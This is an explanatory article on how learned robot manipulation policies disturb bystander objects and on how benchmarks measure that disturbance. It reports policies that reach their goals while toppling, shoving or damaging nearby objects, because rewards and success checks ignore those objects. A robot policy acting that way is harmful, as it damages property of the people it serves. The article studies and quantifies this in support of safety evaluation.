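# How learned robot manipulation policies disturb the objects around their target

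## What is collateral disturbance, and why does a success score miss it?

In robot manipulation, the branch of robotics concerned with grasping, pushing and rearranging things, collateral disturbance is the movement of objects other than the target while a robot does its task. A learned program steers an arm towards one object, and the arm shoves, topples or scatters others on the way. *Towards Disturbance-Free Visual Mobile Manipulation* (Ni, Ehsani and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a simulated kitchen, where a mobile robot with one arm successfully moves a silver pot from a stove burner to the dining table. On the way, its arm and body push a toaster and a coffee maker off the countertop, and the robot then pushes the coffee maker across the kitchen. The episode counts as a success because the pot is on the table, and it would have received the same score if the toaster and coffee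 maker had stayed in place.

An episode is one attempt at a task, from the starting scene to success or the time limit. In this episode, the pot is the target object, which the robot must handle for the task. The toaster and the coffee maker are bystander objects, which are movable objects in the scene that are not part of the task. They are also called "non-target objects" or "distractors" in the literature. Clutter is the set of bystander objects close enough to the target or the arm's path for the robot to see, touch or move them. The success rate is the share of episodes that meet the task's goal condition, regardless of what else happened in them. According to *RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026), most manipulation benchmarks report only the success rate.

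### What training optimises

The policy is the program that steers the arm. It takes in sensor readings, usually camera images and the robot's joint positions, and outputs the next movement. The movement changes the scene, the sensors take a new reading, and the loop repeats until the episode ends. The kitchen comes from the simulator in *ManipulaTHOR* (Ehsani, Han and colleagues, 2021), where the policy has thirteen possible actions, such as driving 20 centimetres forward, shifting the wrist by 5 centimetres, or picking up an object within the gripper's reach. A neural network learns which action to take for a given image, without an engineer writing the rule. Training adjusts the network's weights to improve one number, and anything left out of that number can shape the policy only indirectly.

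In reinforcement learning the number is a reward, which a piece of code computes from the state of the scene. The policy acts, and the training algorithm makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Ehsani and colleagues set the reward at each step to

r = 10·S + 5·P + Δ(arm to object) + Δ(object to goal)

where S is 1 when the task succeeds and 0 otherwise, P is the same for picking the object up, and the two Δ terms are the progress since the last step in bringing the arm to the object and the object to its destination. The toaster appears in none of the four terms. The team did count, when evaluating the agent, how many successes left everything else alone, so they had the problem in view. But that count played no part in the training.

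Discounting can make the problem slightly worse. Ni and colleagues trained agents on this reward with a discount of 0.99 per step, which makes the 10 points for success worth about 4.5 at step 80 and about 3.7 at step 100. If going round the toaster takes those twenty extra steps, the detour reduces the reward by about 0.8 points, while pushing the toaster aside carries no penalty. Collisions reduce the reward only when they delay the robot. In another of their examples, an agent lost so many steps bumping into chairs and a bowl that the episode ended before it had picked up its mug.

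*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gave an early statement of this problem, using the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, the paper argues, it will probably knock over the vase. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for knocking it over, but a room holds too many such objects for anyone to list.

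Vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, mostly learn by imitation instead. The survey *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) identifies behavioural cloning, a plain form of imitation learning, as the dominant method. A person steers the robot through the task while a recorder saves the images and movements, and training adjusts the network until it produces nearly the same movements from the same images. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, collected 20 to 50 successful demonstrations of this sort for each of their real-world tasks. *LeRobot* (2026), a paper on an open-source library for robot learning, notes that one advantage of this method is that nobody has to design a reward.

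Training minimizes a loss, which measures the gap between the predicted movement and the demonstrated one. For example, OpenVLA, an openly available model, divides the range of each component of a movement command into 256 bins and predicts which bin comes next. According to *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025), the training loss depends only on those predictions.

This loss has no term for bystander objects either, but the demonstrations can contain indirect information about them. If a demonstrator steered round a wine glass, the recorded movements include that detour, and a network that copied them perfectly would steer round the glass too. Networks copy imperfectly, however, and a one-centimetre error in open air can add as much to the loss as a one-centimetre error beside the glass, even though only the latter knocks it over.

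Teams often add reinforcement learning after the imitation stage. Shi and colleagues, for instance, minimise a weighted sum of a reinforcement learning loss and an imitation loss. The reward at this stage can be much simpler than ManipulaTHOR's. *Prompt Driven Exploration* (Jiang, Marangola and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward common for these models, which is 1 if the episode completes the task and 0 otherwise. If the task is to open a drawer, any episode that opens the drawer receives a reward of 1. The reward therefore depends entirely on the code that decides whether a task is complete.

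### What the goal condition leaves free

The success score is computed from a goal condition written in code. LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark, has a text file for each task. In the template that *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) reproduces, one block of the file lists the movable objects, another gives their starting places, and a goal block holds the statements that must come true. *WorldFailBench* (2026) lists only four predicates for these statements in one suite of ten tasks: In, On, Close and Turnon. One task in that suite is to put a white mug on the left plate and a yellow and white mug on the right plate, and it succeeds when each mug is on its designated plate. The result depends only on the two mugs and two plates, so it would be the same if any other object were lying on its side or on the floor.

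Scenes often contain such objects. The example file in *LIBERO* (2023) is for the task of opening a cabinet's top drawer and putting a bowl in it, but it also places a plate on the table. Following the instruction doesn't require the robot to touch the plate.

The success check can also end an episode before a disturbance has finished. LIBERO's checker runs after every control step. *From Reasoning to Action* (2026) explains that the episode ends as a success as soon as the goal statements hold, even if the policy has more actions queued. A bottle that the arm has just tipped may still be falling at that point.

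Scores for longer tasks also miss collateral disturbance. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (Rasouli, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of over a thousand simulated household chores that gives partial credit for each sub-goal. In one of the paper's examples, a robot packing a lunch box meets four of six sub-goals and drops the chopping board on the floor. It scores 0.67, the same as if the board had stayed on the counter.

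Success conditions that leave out bystander objects are shorter and let a policy solve the task by any route. Ni and colleagues add that breaking a virtual object has no real consequences and that accurate collision detection is slow. As a rough indication of the slowdown, Ehsani and colleagues trained at about 300 frames per second in ManipulaTHOR, compared with roughly 800 on the same machine for a navigation task with no arm and only rudimentary collision checks. *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) identifies a more basic problem. Most simulators do not model damage, so a coffee maker that falls off the counter changes position but does not break.

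Some measures may even encourage unsafe behaviour. Ni and colleagues suspect this of "success weighted by path length", a popular score in robot navigation, because it favours shortcuts and a shortcut may run through an obstacle. A few newer benchmarks, such as LIBERO-Safety, do include safety in the goal. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *SafeVLA-Bench* that LIBERO-Safety's success rate therefore no longer measures the same thing as LIBERO's.

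### Contact, collision, disturbance, damage

Writers on the subject use these four words loosely, and much of the disagreement between published figures starts there.

Contact is touch of any kind, and manipulation requires it. In an example from Rasouli and colleagues, a robot fetching something from a bed may press harmlessly on the mattress. A collision is unwanted contact between the robot, or what it holds, and anything else, whether or not that thing moves. An agent that runs into a wall, an example from Ni and colleagues, has collided with it but disturbed nothing, because the wall doesn't move.

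Disturbance is a change the robot causes in the position, orientation or condition of a bystander object, such as a chair it shoves aside with its body. Ni and colleagues are nearly right to treat disturbance as a subset of collision, but a robot can also disturb objects without bumping into them. On Ni and colleagues' project page, several agents sent to fetch a spatula bring an unwanted bowl along with it. A coffee maker that slides along a counter can also push over a jar the robot never touched.

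Damage is harm to the condition of anything, including the target object and the robot. Balaji and colleagues model it as a loss of "health" through excessive force, heat or cold, or liquid. Water can damage a laptop without moving it, so a study that tracks only positions will miss the damage. Damage can also occur without any disturbance, as when the robot crushes the egg it was supposed to carry. Disturbance without damage is common. Li and colleagues complain that existing collision counts lump together a 2 mm nudge of a cup and a sweep that knocks the cup off the table. Both are disturbances, but only the sweep is likely to damage the cup.

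Criteria differ on whether an object counts as disturbed if the robot moves it and then puts it back. Ni and colleagues compare positions at the start and end of the episode, so a robot may lift a bowl out of the way, take what was behind it and return the bowl without penalty. They chose this rule deliberately because some tasks need such moves. Ehsani and colleagues use a stricter criterion, under which the arm or the agent must not collide with or move other objects. Read literally, this forbids moving the bowl. The start-and-end rule is more sensible for a cluttered shelf, but it also gives no penalty when the robot knocks over a full cup of coffee and sets it upright again, even though the coffee has spilled.

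### The disturbed share of successes

Two rates are enough to tell how much of a policy's success came at the expense of bystander objects. Let G be 1 for an episode that meets the goal condition and 0 otherwise, and let D be 1 for an episode in which the robot disturbs a bystander object by more than a stated tolerance. The success rate is the average of G over all episodes. Success without disturbance is the average of G × (1 − D), again over all episodes; Li and colleagues define their collision-free success rate in the same form. Dividing the second by the first gives the fraction of successes that were clean, and the rest is what matters here:

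disturbed share of successes = 1 − (success without disturbance ÷ success rate)

Suppose a policy meets the goal in 80 of 100 episodes, and in 60 of those 80 it also leaves the bystander objects alone. The disturbed share is 1 − 60/80, or 25% of successes. Subtracting the two rates instead gives 20 percentage points, which is the share of all episodes that succeeded and disturbed something. Fan and colleagues report a similar difference as the "success-but-unsafe rate" and divide it by the success rate to get the share among successes, although "unsafe" in their benchmark also covers problems such as excessive force and a tilted load. For the original ManipulaTHOR agent, the disturbed share is about one half, based on Ni and colleagues' figures.

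The success rate and the rate of success without disturbance have to come from the same episodes. An overall disturbance rate can't replace the second, because it also counts disturbances in failed episodes. If a policy succeeds in 80 of 100 episodes and disturbs something in 40, those 40 may include all 20 failures or none of them. The share of successes with a disturbance could then be anywhere from 25% to 50%.

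The disturbed share also excludes failed trials. A policy that succeeds cleanly in 4 of 100 trials and knocks everything off the table in the other 96 has a disturbed share of zero.

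## How is disturbance measured in simulation?

Computing the disturbed share means classifying each episode as disturbed or not, which requires a threshold for how much object movement counts. The movement data is easy to get because the simulator stores every object's position and orientation at every step. Ni and colleagues measured disturbance instead of collision partly for this reason, and partly because their agents sensed the scene only through a camera and had little chance of learning to avoid contacts that left no visible trace.

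Benchmarks score disturbance in very different ways. Some add up the movement of all objects, while others use only the object that moved furthest. Some check only the final scene, while others check every step. The same robot motion can therefore pass on one benchmark and fail on another.

### Summed final displacement

Ni and colleagues measure how far everything has moved by the end of the episode. If x_i(t) is the position of object i at step t, and the episode ends at step T, the disturbance distance is

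d = Σ ‖x_i(T) − x_i(0)‖

where the sum runs over every object except the target. An episode counts as a success without disturbance if it meets the goal and d is below about 1 cm.

The 1 cm limit applies to the total movement across the scene. If six objects each shift by 2 mm, the total is 12 mm and the episode fails, even though each shift is too small to notice, while an episode in which a single object moves 9 mm passes. A crowded kitchen is therefore harder to leave "undisturbed" than a bare one, even if the robot is equally careful in both. The formula uses only positions, so an object that rotates in place adds nothing to d.

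Agents trained with a penalty on d were free to move an object and put it back, and they did so in about 5% of test episodes.

A single cut-off doesn't distinguish a 2 cm push from knocking a coffee maker onto the floor. Ni and colleagues therefore also plot success against the amount of disturbance allowed, once for total distance and once for the number of objects disturbed. For their best agents, success without disturbance rises from about 47% when 1 cm is allowed to around 80% at 1 m. Readers who think 1 cm is too strict can use the curve to find the success rate for another limit, which few later benchmarks let them do.

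### Displacement or rotation of any object

In RoboPRO, Li and colleagues check each non-target object separately and record an object collision if any of them moves by more than 1 cm or turns by more than 0.1 radians (about 5.7 degrees). They set both limits empirically. The rotation limit detects a pan whose handle swings out over the edge of the counter while its centre stays in place, but it also counts a plain round cup that harmlessly turns slightly about its own axis.

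A second event occurs when the robot applies a sustained force of more than 10 newtons, roughly the weight of one kilogram, to fixed furniture. Displacement can't detect this contact because the furniture doesn't move. An episode has a collision if either event occurs, and the "hard success rate" is the share of all episodes that reach the goal without a collision.

The hard success rate differs slightly from the rate of success without disturbance because it also counts furniture collisions as failures. A robot that leans on a shelf while fetching a cup fails the test even if every object stays in place. Li and colleagues report object and furniture collisions separately, and clutter raised object collisions roughly tenfold while hardly changing furniture collisions. But they don't split the hard success rate in the same way, so it can only be used to estimate the share of successes in which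 the robot disturbed other objects.

The paper also doesn't specify how long a force must last to be "sustained", or whether an object's change of position is measured at the end of the episode or at any point during it. If it is measured only at the end, a bottle that the robot moves aside and then returns would count as not having moved.

### Largest displacement and its severity

In SafeVLA-Bench, Fan and colleagues run policies on existing tasks from LIBERO and from RoboCasa-365, which is set in simulated kitchens. They check recordings of the runs against up to eight safety rules, which they call clauses. One clause concerns bystander objects. The others cover contact forces, the tilt of a carried object, a slipping grasp, the torque in the robot's joints and contact between parts of the arm.

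For the bystander clause, the signal at each step is the displacement of whichever object has moved furthest from its starting place:

s(t) = max ‖x_i(t) − x_i(0)‖

Fan and colleagues require the largest displacement of any surrounding object to stay below 5 mm throughout the episode, a limit they chose as the boundary between touching an object and pushing it. Two objects that move 4 mm each therefore pass, although their total of 8 mm would take up most of the total displacement that Ni and colleagues allow. An episode fails even if the robot returns an object it has moved 5 mm or more, because the check covers every step. Both measures use only positions.

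The clause also gives a number for how narrowly the robot passed or failed. At each step, the software subtracts the signal from the limit, and it keeps the smallest result:

ρ = min over t of (5 mm − s(t))

Robustness, written ρ, is a signed margin that shows how far a run stayed within a limit or exceeded it. It comes from signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating rules about measurements over time. If the rule is that no bystander object may move more than 5 mm, ρ is +2 mm when the largest movement is 3 mm and −2 mm when it is 7 mm. A negative value means the run violated the rule.

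Millimetres can't be compared with newtons or degrees, so the team converts each margin to a common scale, the Violation Severity Index. It divides the overshoot by the distance between the limit and a "severe anchor", a value that clearly exceeds what the clause is meant to tolerate:

severity = min(1, max(0, −ρ) ÷ (anchor − limit))

For bystander objects, the limit is 5 mm and the anchor, the displacement that scores 1, is 10 mm. A 7 mm nudge exceeds the limit by 2 mm, and the anchor exceeds it by 5 mm, so the nudge scores 2/5, or 0.4.

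Any displacement of 10 mm or more scores 1. A 6 mm nudge and a 9 mm nudge therefore get different scores, but a bottle pushed by a centimetre and a bottle swept off the table both score 1, even though the second difference matters much more. Looser versions of the clause cover a wider range of displacements. With a limit of 2 cm and an anchor of 5 cm, for example, a 3 cm shove scores a third.

Equal scores also don't mean equal harm, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge. The limit for contact force is 200 newtons and its anchor is 400, so hitting a shelf with 280 newtons scores 0.4. The 7 mm nudge gets the same score, though most owners would worry more about the hit to the shelf.

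An episode's score is the highest severity among its clauses, and the published index is the average score over all episodes, counting safe ones as 0. An average of 0.1 could mean that 10% of episodes had violations of severity 1, or that 25% had violations of severity 0.4. Fan and colleagues therefore also define an average over only the unsafe episodes.

The meaning of the displacement figures also depends on the task, because the benchmark switches off the bystander clause for tasks that involve moving a door, drawer, knob or button. Otherwise, every successful drawer opening would count as a violation, since the drawer has to leave its starting position. But the clause is off for the whole episode, so knocking over a mug on the way to the drawer doesn't count as a bystander violation.

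The clause applied in 12,240 of 14,400 LIBERO episodes but in only 2,700 of 8,100 RoboCasa-365 episodes. The violation rate was 4.7% among those 2,700 episodes, but about 1.6% over all 8,100. The paper's breakdown by policy uses all episodes, so it understates how often the RoboCasa-365 policies disturb bystander objects, which were not checked in two thirds of their episodes.

### Falls and large shifts in household chores

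A kitchen chore can last minutes and involve a dozen objects, and a limit of 5 mm or 1 cm would fail almost any attempt. Rasouli and colleagues use a much looser one in their scores for BEHAVIOR-1K. The benchmark's own partial-credit score can be written as

Q = (1/N) Σ g_i

where g_i is 1 if sub-goal i holds at the end and 0 otherwise. The first modified score, sQ, withdraws credit for a sub-goal if the robot mistreated the object involved:

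sQ = (1/N) Σ g_i · p_i · h_i

Here p_i is 0 if an object that should stand upright, such as a kettle or a mug, ends up tilted by more than 30 degrees, and h_i is 0 if the robot drops or mishandles a fragile or otherwise critical object. In one example, a robot puts three appliances in a cabinet but drops the mixer along the way and leaves the cabinet open, so Q is 3/4 and sQ is 2/4.

This still concerns only the objects in the sub-goals. The second score, seQ, adds M "support objects", such as a chopping board, which the robot uses or works around without having to deliver them anywhere:

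seQ = (Σ g_i · p_i · h_i + Σ s_j) ÷ (N + M)

Each s_j starts at 1 and becomes 0 if the robot moves the object more than 10 cm from its original position or causes a hazard with it, such as making it fall. Touching the object without doing either leaves s_j at 1.

In the lunch-box example from the previous section, the robot met four of six sub-goals and dropped the chopping board. There are two support objects, the box and the board, so seQ is (4 + 1)/8 = 0.625. If the board had stayed on the counter, seQ would have been (4 + 2)/8 = 0.75, an upper value that Rasouli and colleagues also report and call seQ-Oracle. Dropping the board therefore lowered seQ by 0.125. The gap between seQ and the Q of 0.67 is smaller and understates this penalty.

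A robot that does nothing earns full credit for the support objects because they start out where they belong, and this can inflate seQ. In the cabbage-cooking task, the policy that won the benchmark's 2025 challenge met none of the sub-goals, so its Q was 0, but its seQ was 0.389. Its seQ would have been 0.556 if it had disturbed no support objects. The disturbance is measured by the drop from 0.556 to 0.389, not by the difference between seQ and Q.

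The seQ score also covers only objects that belong to the task, so it is a partial measure of disturbance to bystander objects. Rasouli and colleagues made this choice to keep the computation simple and because a robot can be expected to know about the objects in its task description. If the robot breaks a vase that is on the same counter but isn't part of the task, it loses no points.

### Strict collision avoidance

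*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SafeLIBERO, a benchmark that adds everyday objects as obstacles to 16 LIBERO tasks, because the original tasks rarely have anything in the arm's way. The obstacles stand near the target in half of the 32 scenarios and block the path in the other half. Each scenario has 50 episodes, for a total of 1,600.

Its safety measure is the collision avoidance rate, the percentage of "strictly collision-free episodes". The paper gives no force or distance threshold for a collision. Li and colleagues list the paper among the studies that treat any contact as a collision, and the word "strictly" suggests the same.

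A contact test exaggerates harm, but it detects hard collisions that a displacement test misses. A heavy pot may move only 3 mm when the arm hits it hard, which is within every displacement limit above, but the same blow might have sent a lighter object across the table.

Collisions don't end an episode in SafeLIBERO, so a robot can hit an obstacle and still succeed. Hu and colleagues report the success rate and the collision avoidance rate, but not the share of episodes that succeeded without a collision, which would have been easy to compute. Readers therefore can't work out what share of the successes involved a collision.

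### Damage on a health scale

OopsieVerse, by Balaji and colleagues, measures harm instead of movement. Its core is DamageSim, an add-on for the simulators OmniGibson and RoboCasa. Each part of the robot and of every object starts with a health of 100. At each step, the software computes the damage from forces, temperature and liquids and subtracts it from the part's health. Health never recovers, and an object's overall health equals that of its least healthy part.

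Mechanical damage starts from the contact forces on a part. The software splits each force into a component along the direction in which the part is accelerating and a component at right angles to it. A large first component suggests a blow, since the force is changing the part's motion. A large second component suggests squeezing or pressing, where the part can't get away. The two add up to a load:

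load = α · F_along + β · F_across

damage per step = Λ · max(load − E, 0)

E is the load the part can take without harm, and Λ sets how quickly damage builds up above it. The weights α and β reflect what the object is sensitive to. A paper cup survives a fall better than a squeeze, so it would have a large β. For example, a glass might have E = 50 newtons, Λ = 0.1 per newton and both weights equal to 1. A 120-newton knock that lasts one step removes 0.1 × (120 − 50) = 7 points and leaves the glass at 93. If the robot keeps pressing with the same force, the glass loses another 7 points at every step.

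Thermal damage works the same way, with an upper and a lower temperature limit for each object. Fluid damage depends on how many simulated liquid particles touch a part, with a low limit for a laptop and a very high one for a waterproof bowl. Only OmniGibson simulates temperature and liquids, so the RoboCasa version covers only mechanical damage.

Balaji and colleagues count a task as safely completed if it meets the goal and every object's health stays above 95. In their tests of vision-language-action models, they allow no damage at all. Both criteria include the target object, so a completion can count as unsafe even if only the target is damaged.

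The accompanying benchmark has 32 tasks based on 21 designs, some of which are used in both simulators. Most tasks allow a risky shortcut, such as pushing a cereal box onto a shelf past fragile items or pouring water beside a laptop. Policies can complete a task far more often than they complete it safely. For example, GR00T, a vision-language-action model from Nvidia, opened a microwave door in 92% of episodes but did so without damage in only 4%.

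The benchmark also reports average health over all episodes, including failures. In a task of moving an object from a counter to a microwave, GR00T succeeded in 20% of episodes and caused no damage in those successes. Average health was still only 29, so the failed attempts must have done a lot of harm. The share of successes with disturbance would have been zero here because it excludes failures.

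This level of detail requires someone to set the limits for each object by hand. Balaji and colleagues also acknowledge that their formulas only approximate how things break, burn or short-circuit. Most of their experiments don't directly test the key question of whether a low score in simulation corresponds to harm in reality.

The health score was first used to select training data. People steered a simulated robot through five tasks, some with a live display of every object's health and some without. A policy trained on all the recordings wiped a countertop successfully every time but did so safely in only 35% of episodes. Policies were safer when trained only on recordings from people who had seen the display. Removing the damaging episodes from the mixed data also made policies safer, as did removing just the moments that led up to damage.

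The team then subtracted damage from the reward in reinforcement learning. Safe completion rose from 13% to 33% when shelving a cereal box, from 20% to 100% when moving a cup of water, and from almost zero to over 80% when placing a plate. These results show that a policy can learn to raise the score, but not that the score measures damage accurately.

The best evidence for that comes from a real robot arm. Balaji and colleagues transferred two kinds of policy from simulation to the arm, one trained on demonstrations collected without the health display and the other on recordings with the damaging episodes removed. Each made 20 attempts, half at shelving the cereal box and half at pouring water. Real objects have no health values, so the team looked for visible harm such as toppled fragile objects or water on the laptop. The first policy behaved unsafely in 15 attempts and the second in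 3. They completed the task in 14 and 15 attempts, respectively.

The simulated score does detect coarse harms such as spills and falls, at least in two tasks. Twenty attempts are too few to show whether a health of 95 is the right threshold. The policies also received the objects' positions directly, which avoids the errors of estimating them from camera images.

### Five events under six measures

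The table below applies all six measures to the same events. In each case the robot reaches its goal, touches the object gently and disturbs nothing else. Rasouli and colleagues' score tracks the object, and Fan and colleagues' bystander clause is switched on. The glass is 12 cm tall and 6 cm wide.

| Measure | Box nudged 7 mm | Box shoved 3 cm | Glass tipped over | Box moved 5 cm and returned | Pan turned 30° on the spot |
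|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ni and colleagues: summed final displacement, 1 cm | Clean | Disturbed | Disturbed | Clean | Clean |
| Li and colleagues: any object, 1 cm or 0.1 rad | Clean | Disturbed | Disturbed | Depends on when the check runs | Disturbed |
| Fan and colleagues: largest displacement, 5 mm | Violation, severity 0.4 | Violation, severity 1 | Violation, severity 1 | Violation, severity 1 | Clean |
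| Rasouli and colleagues: fall or 10 cm shift | Clean | Clean | Violation if tipping counts as a fall | Clean | Clean |
| Hu and colleagues: strict collision, read as any contact | Collision | Collision | Collision | Collision | Collision |
| Balaji and colleagues: health above 95 | Safe | Safe | Depends on how hard it lands | Safe | Safe |

The six measures give conflicting results for every event. Even the 3 cm shove, which anyone watching would call a disturbance, doesn't count as one under the two measures that cover only serious consequences.

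The measures come closest to agreeing on the tipped glass. Even those that use only positions can detect it, because the glass pivots on the edge of its base and its centre ends up about 9 cm to the side and 3 cm lower. If the simulator records the position of the base instead, the shift is still about 4 cm. Both shifts are far more than 1 cm, though less than the 10 cm that Rasouli and colleagues allow. The pan better illustrates what position-only measures miss, because its centre doesn't move.

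### What happens when the limit changes

Fan and colleagues tested how much their results depend on the 5 mm limit by rescoring the same recorded episodes with limits of 10 mm and 50 mm, leaving the other clauses unchanged. The table gives averages over 18 policies on LIBERO and nine on RoboCasa-365.

| Displacement limit | LIBERO episodes with no violation | LIBERO successes with a violation | RoboCasa-365 episodes with no violation |
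|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 78.1% | 19.6% | 49.1% |
| 10 mm | 80.3% | 17.4% | 49.2% |
| 50 mm | 84.5% | 13.1% | 49.3% |

These percentages cover all clauses, so they understate how much the limit affects the number of displacements flagged. At 5 mm, the bystander clause flagged about 8.2% of all LIBERO episodes. Raising the limit to 10 mm cleared 2.2% of all episodes, so at least a quarter of the flagged displacements were smaller than 10 mm. By the same calculation, at least three quarters were smaller than 50 mm. The true shares may be higher, because an episode that also broke another clause still counts as unsafe whatever the displacement limit.

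Most of the disturbances that a 5 mm limit detects on LIBERO are therefore fairly small pushes. Citing the resulting rate as evidence that robots knock things over would be an overstatement. A 4 cm push can still be serious if the object is near the edge of a table, which none of the displacement measures accounts for.

The limit in the bystander clause hardly matters on RoboCasa-365, since the clause applies to few episodes and excessive force causes many of the violations. Force limits also have a larger effect on LIBERO, where lowering them from 200 to 100 newtons reduces the share of episodes without a violation from 78.1% to 60.9%, and raising them to 500 newtons increases the share to 87.0%.

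The ranking of policies is more stable than the rates. Fan and colleagues compared the orderings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orderings and around 0 for unrelated ones. When they doubled the displacement limit, tau for the safety ranking was 0.83, and the safest policy stayed the same in all five groups of tasks. At 50 mm, tau fell to 0.66. They attribute this to a change in what the clause measures, since a 50 mm limit no longer separates a touch from a push. Their explanation is reasonable, but it also means that the policies that nudge objects least aren't always the ones that shove them least.

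### When to look

Displacement violations also last longer than force violations. Fan and colleagues measured the longest unbroken stretch of each violation in control steps of a twentieth of a second. The median for bystander displacement was 42 steps on LIBERO and 47 on RoboCasa-365, or a little over two seconds. The median for contact force was one step on LIBERO and four on RoboCasa-365. An object the robot has pushed away usually stays displaced, so many of the displacement stretches probably ended only because the episode did.

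Checking the final scene detects most of the displacement that checking at every step would. Ni and colleagues use final positions, while Fan and colleagues use the largest displacement, but this difference matters mainly when a robot puts things back. More of the disagreement between their results probably comes from the size of the limit they set and whether they add movements up.

Measuring force requires a record of every simulation step, and even then the result is sensitive to how violations are counted. When Fan and colleagues counted only forces that stayed above 200 newtons for at least two consecutive steps, 64% of the force violations on LIBERO and 30% of those on RoboCasa-365 disappeared. Some of the short peaks may not reflect real impacts of that strength. MuJoCo, the physics engine for both sets of tasks, computes contact once per simulation step, which smooths out brief impacts,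 so their measured strength depends partly on the software. Positions are less affected by this problem, so a displacement count is more dependable, though it misses hard impacts on objects too heavy to move.

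## How is disturbance measured on real robots?

Displacement is the easiest disturbance to measure in simulation and the hardest to measure on a real robot. Fan and colleagues listed the nine signals their safety rules use and worked out what a physical robot would need to measure each one. Three, including joint torque and whether the gripper is holding something, are available on an ordinary arm. Five need careful calibration, and some of those also need a common add-on such as a wrist force sensor. The ninth, the displacement of bystander objects, needs equipment outside the robot, because an arm's joint sensors can't track the position of a cup beside it.

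The same gap affects training. In *SafePicking*, Wada, James and Davison (2022) trained a robot in simulation to pull objects out of piles, with a penalty for moving the rest of the pile. They used simulation partly because it is difficult to track real objects well enough to compute the penalty. Researchers use cruder substitutes for tests on hardware.

### Tracking objects and sensing force

External tracking is the closest substitute for a simulator's records. Fan and colleagues name three options. Motion capture uses several cameras to follow dots attached to each object. Fiducial markers are printed patterns whose position and angle software can compute from an image. Pose estimation uses software to work out an object's position and orientation from ordinary camera views. Any of these would give each object's position over time, so the displacement formulas from simulation would work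 unchanged.

Markers could change the behaviour being measured, because a learned policy that steers by camera images may never have been trained on objects with black-and-white patterns stuck to them. *SceneReplica* (Khargonkar, Allu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for picking and placing real objects, avoided markers because they make test scenes look unnatural.

Pose estimation does not require altering the objects, but it is less precise. When a grasp fails, Khargonkar and colleagues blame the pose estimate only if its error exceeds a tenth of the object's diameter. For an object 20 cm across, that allows an error of 2 cm, four times the 5 mm displacement limit in Fan and colleagues' benchmark. An estimate accurate enough for grasping can therefore be too imprecise to determine whether the robot nudged the object.

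Force sensors measure collisions rather than disturbance. A sensor at the wrist registers forces on the gripper and whatever it holds, so it can detect a carried pot hitting a shelf but not an elbow hitting a vase. To cover the rest of the arm, software can compare the torque at each joint with the torque the arm's motion should require, and attribute the difference to outside contact. Fan and colleagues point out that this gives one combined force, so simultaneous contacts are hard to separate. No sensor on the robot registers one object pushing another, as when a sliding coffee maker knocks over a jar.

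Contact with light objects is also hard to detect from force readings. An empty 20-gram cup with a friction coefficient of 0.3 starts to slide under about 0.06 newtons, so a robot can push it off a table without producing a noticeable force reading.

### Judging from video

A person can detect most of the disturbance that matters by watching a recording, without extra equipment. Fan and colleagues tried this in a pilot on the SO-101, a low-cost arm with five joints, a gripper and two cameras. They fine-tuned SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, on 200 demonstrations recorded on the same arm. The robot had to pick up one of four grocery items from a table that also held several other household objects and put it in a box. It made ten attempts with each item.

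The team could score only two of its eight kinds of violation, bystander displacement and unstable grasps. Four of the others require calibrated force or torque sensing, which the arm lacks. The team also excluded tilting the target, because the targets were sealed packages that tilting did not harm, and contact between parts of the arm, because it had no validated model for detecting such contact. It counted bystander displacement if any non-target object visibly slid or tipped at any time in the episode, compared with the first frame. It counted an unstable grasp if the target visibly slid in the gripper's fingers or fell before the intended release. It scored grasps only in the 28 episodes in which the robot lifted the target.

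| Target | Task completed | Bystander moved | Target slipped or fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry jello | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Butter | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 7 |
| Fruit punch | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 5 |
| Blue can | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 6 |
| All | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 6 of 28 |

Four of the 26 successful episodes (about 15%) were unsafe. In all four, the target slipped or fell but still ended up in the box. A bystander object also moved in one of the four, the only such case among the 26 successes. The pilot therefore shows that a real robot can succeed unsafely, but it is weak evidence about collateral disturbance.

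These counts are too small to estimate a rate precisely. The 95% Wilson interval is about 6% to 34% for 4 in 26, and about 1% to 19% for 1 in 26. Estimating a rate of 15% to within five percentage points would take roughly 200 successful episodes. The intervals also assume that every label is right, but one author labelled each episode once, so we can't tell how often a second viewer would have disagreed.

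The robot moved a bystander in 4 of its 14 failures and 1 of its 26 successes. The blue can had both the fewest successes and the most displaced bystanders. Failures may disturb more because a robot that fumbles a grasp spends longer among the other objects, but with only five events, the pattern could also be chance.

People are better at spotting falls than small slides, and a viewer may well miss a 6 mm slide that would fail an episode in simulation. Counting only toppled or dropped objects avoids this problem because two people will rarely disagree about whether a bottle fell over. Balaji and colleagues relied on visible harm of this kind in their real-robot tests. However, a robot can then push everything on the table several centimetres without any disturbance being counted.

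Some hardware tests produce no count of disturbances. Hu and colleagues ran AEGIS, their add-on safety layer for vision-language-action models, on a real robot and presented the outcome as video, without a collision rate. A video of the robot avoiding an obstacle once doesn't establish how often it would do so.

### Taking one object out of a pile

The most careful hardware measurements come from research on the narrower problem of removing one object from a pile or shelf without upsetting its neighbours. In *Learning Vision-Based Physics Intuition Models for Non-Disruptive Object Extraction*, Ahuja, Admoni and Steinfeld (2020) predicted disturbance before the robot moved. Other researchers had already trained neural networks on simulated images to judge whether a scene was stable. Ahuja and colleagues added the object the robot was considering as an input, so the network could estimate whether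 removing that object would disrupt the rest and which direction was safest. They reported that these estimates could guide a robot's choice in simulated and real scenes. A robot can use such predictions to leave risky objects alone, but someone still has to check what happens when it removes one.

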